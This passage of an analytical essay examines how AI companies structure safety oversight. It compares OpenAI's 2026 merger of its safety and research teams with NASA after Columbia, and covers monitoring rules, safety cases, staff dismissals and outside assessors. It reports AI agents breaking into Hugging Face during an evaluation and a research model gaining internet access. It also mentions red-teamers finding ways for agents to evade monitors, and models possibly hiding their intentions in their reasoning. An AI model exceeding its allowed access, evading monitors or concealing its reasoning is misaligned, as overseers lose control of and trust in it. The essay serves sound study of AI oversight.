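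The Board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions to them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies, analyse hazards throughout the shuttle's life, and independently verify that each launch was ready. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Board also wanted headquarters to have direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff, with separate funding.

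By this standard, OpenAI's merger could correct one of NASA's faults, because it brings safety staff closer to the design. It could also repeat the other, because their leader is responsible for research too, and so presumably for some of its deadlines. The Board's remedy would let a company avoid both faults. Safety engineers can work on a design from the beginning while someone outside the project controls their budget and backs their objections.

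The comparison with NASA fails in two ways. First, control over exceptions is powerful only if there are written requirements. The shuttle had detailed ones, which the foam clearly violated, but nobody has comparable requirements for an AI system's goals. Second, NASA's headquarters was above the shuttle programme and had other responsibilities, whereas an AI company's top managers depend on the same products as its researchers do. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when it made these changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). A safety team that reported directly to the chief executive would still face pressure to release products, even though it would be independent of the research department.

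### What followed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The dates don't support blaming the merger for the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI has closed Mission Alignment |
| July 10 | Wired reports the merger of safety and research |
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
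| End of July | OpenAI divides up Preparedness work, according to the Financial Times |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes guidelines for safety cases |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors |

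The merger and the break-in happened in the same month. The new structure was at most a few weeks old, so staff must have built most of the models and test systems involved under the old one. The break-in also came weeks before the reported end of the Preparedness team, so that change could not have caused it. Because the team still existed at the time, the break-in counts against the idea that a separate team is enough. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* highlights Brockman's later statement that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. Judging such capabilities was part of the Preparedness team's job, although Brockman did not say who had made the mistake.

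OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the pause ended. The company had previously monitored only what it considered the riskiest work, but it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level used tools. Detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

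This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. The figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise to Superalignment. That team had to ask for its computing power, whereas the amount used for monitoring rises automatically as OpenAI runs its models more. Building safety into the research process can therefore protect its access to computing power. But monitoring uses that power to watch today's models, not to research how to align much more capable ones.

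When the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to continue, as the Columbia investigators thought it should be.

Suppose 5 of 100 such alerts are real, and staff can settle 80 percent of each kind, real and false, in half an hour. That leaves 20 unsettled alerts, 1 real and 19 false. Under OpenAI's rule, staff pause for all 20. If they had to prove danger before pausing, they would avoid 19 needless pauses, but the one real violation would continue. People responsible only for safety have little reason to mind the needless pauses, while people responsible for a training schedule have a strong reason to declare alerts false too quickly. A merged leadership is responsible for both safety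 and the schedule, which could improve its judgement or put more pressure on whoever answers the alerts.

The rule also depends on the monitors continuing to work. Fortune (2026) notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. This is the usual problem of keeping a test out of training, and solving it takes close cooperation between the people who run the monitors and those who set the rewards.

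OpenAI paused again in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The first pause followed an attack on another company, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop because its own staff were worried. The September pause followed a smaller incident and is better evidence that a company with merged teams can stop.

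During the second pause, OpenAI proposed requiring itself to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these should ideally become safety cases, which are detailed arguments from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. By November, OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

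Safety cases could begin to supply the written requirements that AI lacks. The people who know the model are best able to write these cases, which favours merged teams. But someone who wants training to continue should not be the only judge of the safety case for continuing it.

### Staff who left or lost their jobs

Several of the people who might have judged such arguments were leaving OpenAI. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, those who left in the summer included OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, according to Axios. Senior managers in sales and operations left at about the same time, so the departures may not all have been about safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) quotes him as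 calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

Also in October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Wang had helped lead the work on safety cases. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of the break-in. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work while the investigation was under way.

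This is their side of the dispute, and it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them, but their wider point doesn't depend on that. They say former colleagues have become afraid to speak openly because nobody knows which conduct is now forbidden, and they ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Staff who fear for their jobs can make little use of the power to object, whether they work in a separate safety team or in the research department.

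### Outside assessors

An outside assessor doesn't depend on the company for a career. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of models before release. For GPT-5, the tests it arranged included deception, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work. But testing one model just before release comes late in its development and reveals little about how the company trains and uses models internally.

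In early 2026, METR tried a broader approach, examining companies rather than particular products. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI. The companies could still decide which private information METR disclosed.

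With such access, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI's own staff could have found these gaps, but the outside researchers had no stake in OpenAI's schedule and could tell the public what they found.

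In September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break the promise. But OpenAI went ahead, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

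Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It gave six METR employees access much like its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It compared the METR employees to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, while a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave.

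Outside assessors have the independence that NASA's safety staff lacked, but not the authority that the Columbia investigators wanted to give a new body. They can publish a warning, but they can't refuse an exception or stop a launch. They also depend on insiders who know what to show them. Korbak and colleagues describe frequent contact between staff and outsiders as essential to building trust during the investigation of the break-in. A company could therefore weaken its assessors without changing their contracts, by making its staff nervous about talking to them.

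An assessor's independence also depends on its other work for the industry. Goodfire, for example, develops interpretability tools for both training and examining models. If OpenAI trained a model with Goodfire's tools, it would need someone else's tools to check the result.

### Whether safety researchers should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which called on safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If they did, how those companies arranged their safety teams would matter much less. Bengio was already working outside them, developing Scientist AI at his own nonprofit.

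Although they lost their jobs, Korbak and colleagues urged their former coworkers to keep holding OpenAI to its mission. They argue that people who work on safety inside the company see risks before anyone else does. Outsiders could discover the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, only because the company gave them access.

Whether a safety researcher does more good by leaving a company depends partly on who would replace them. Suppose the researcher prevents 10 serious mistakes a year. If a replacement would prevent 8, leaving would result in 2 more mistakes a year, and useful work elsewhere could easily make up for that. If the company would leave the post empty or hire someone who never objects, all 10 would happen. A mass departure would make good replacements harder to find, but it would also put pressure on the company that one resignation does not. Leike's resignation drew a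 public reply from Altman and Brockman, but it did not stop OpenAI from dissolving his team.

Safety staff who stay can also help a company look safer than it is. This is most likely where they can advise but not stop anything, as at NASA. Safety staff there attended the meetings about Columbia's wing, but nobody had looked at the damage when the shuttle began its fatal descent. A researcher deciding whether to stay could therefore ask when an objection from the safety staff last delayed a model, and what happened to the person who made it.
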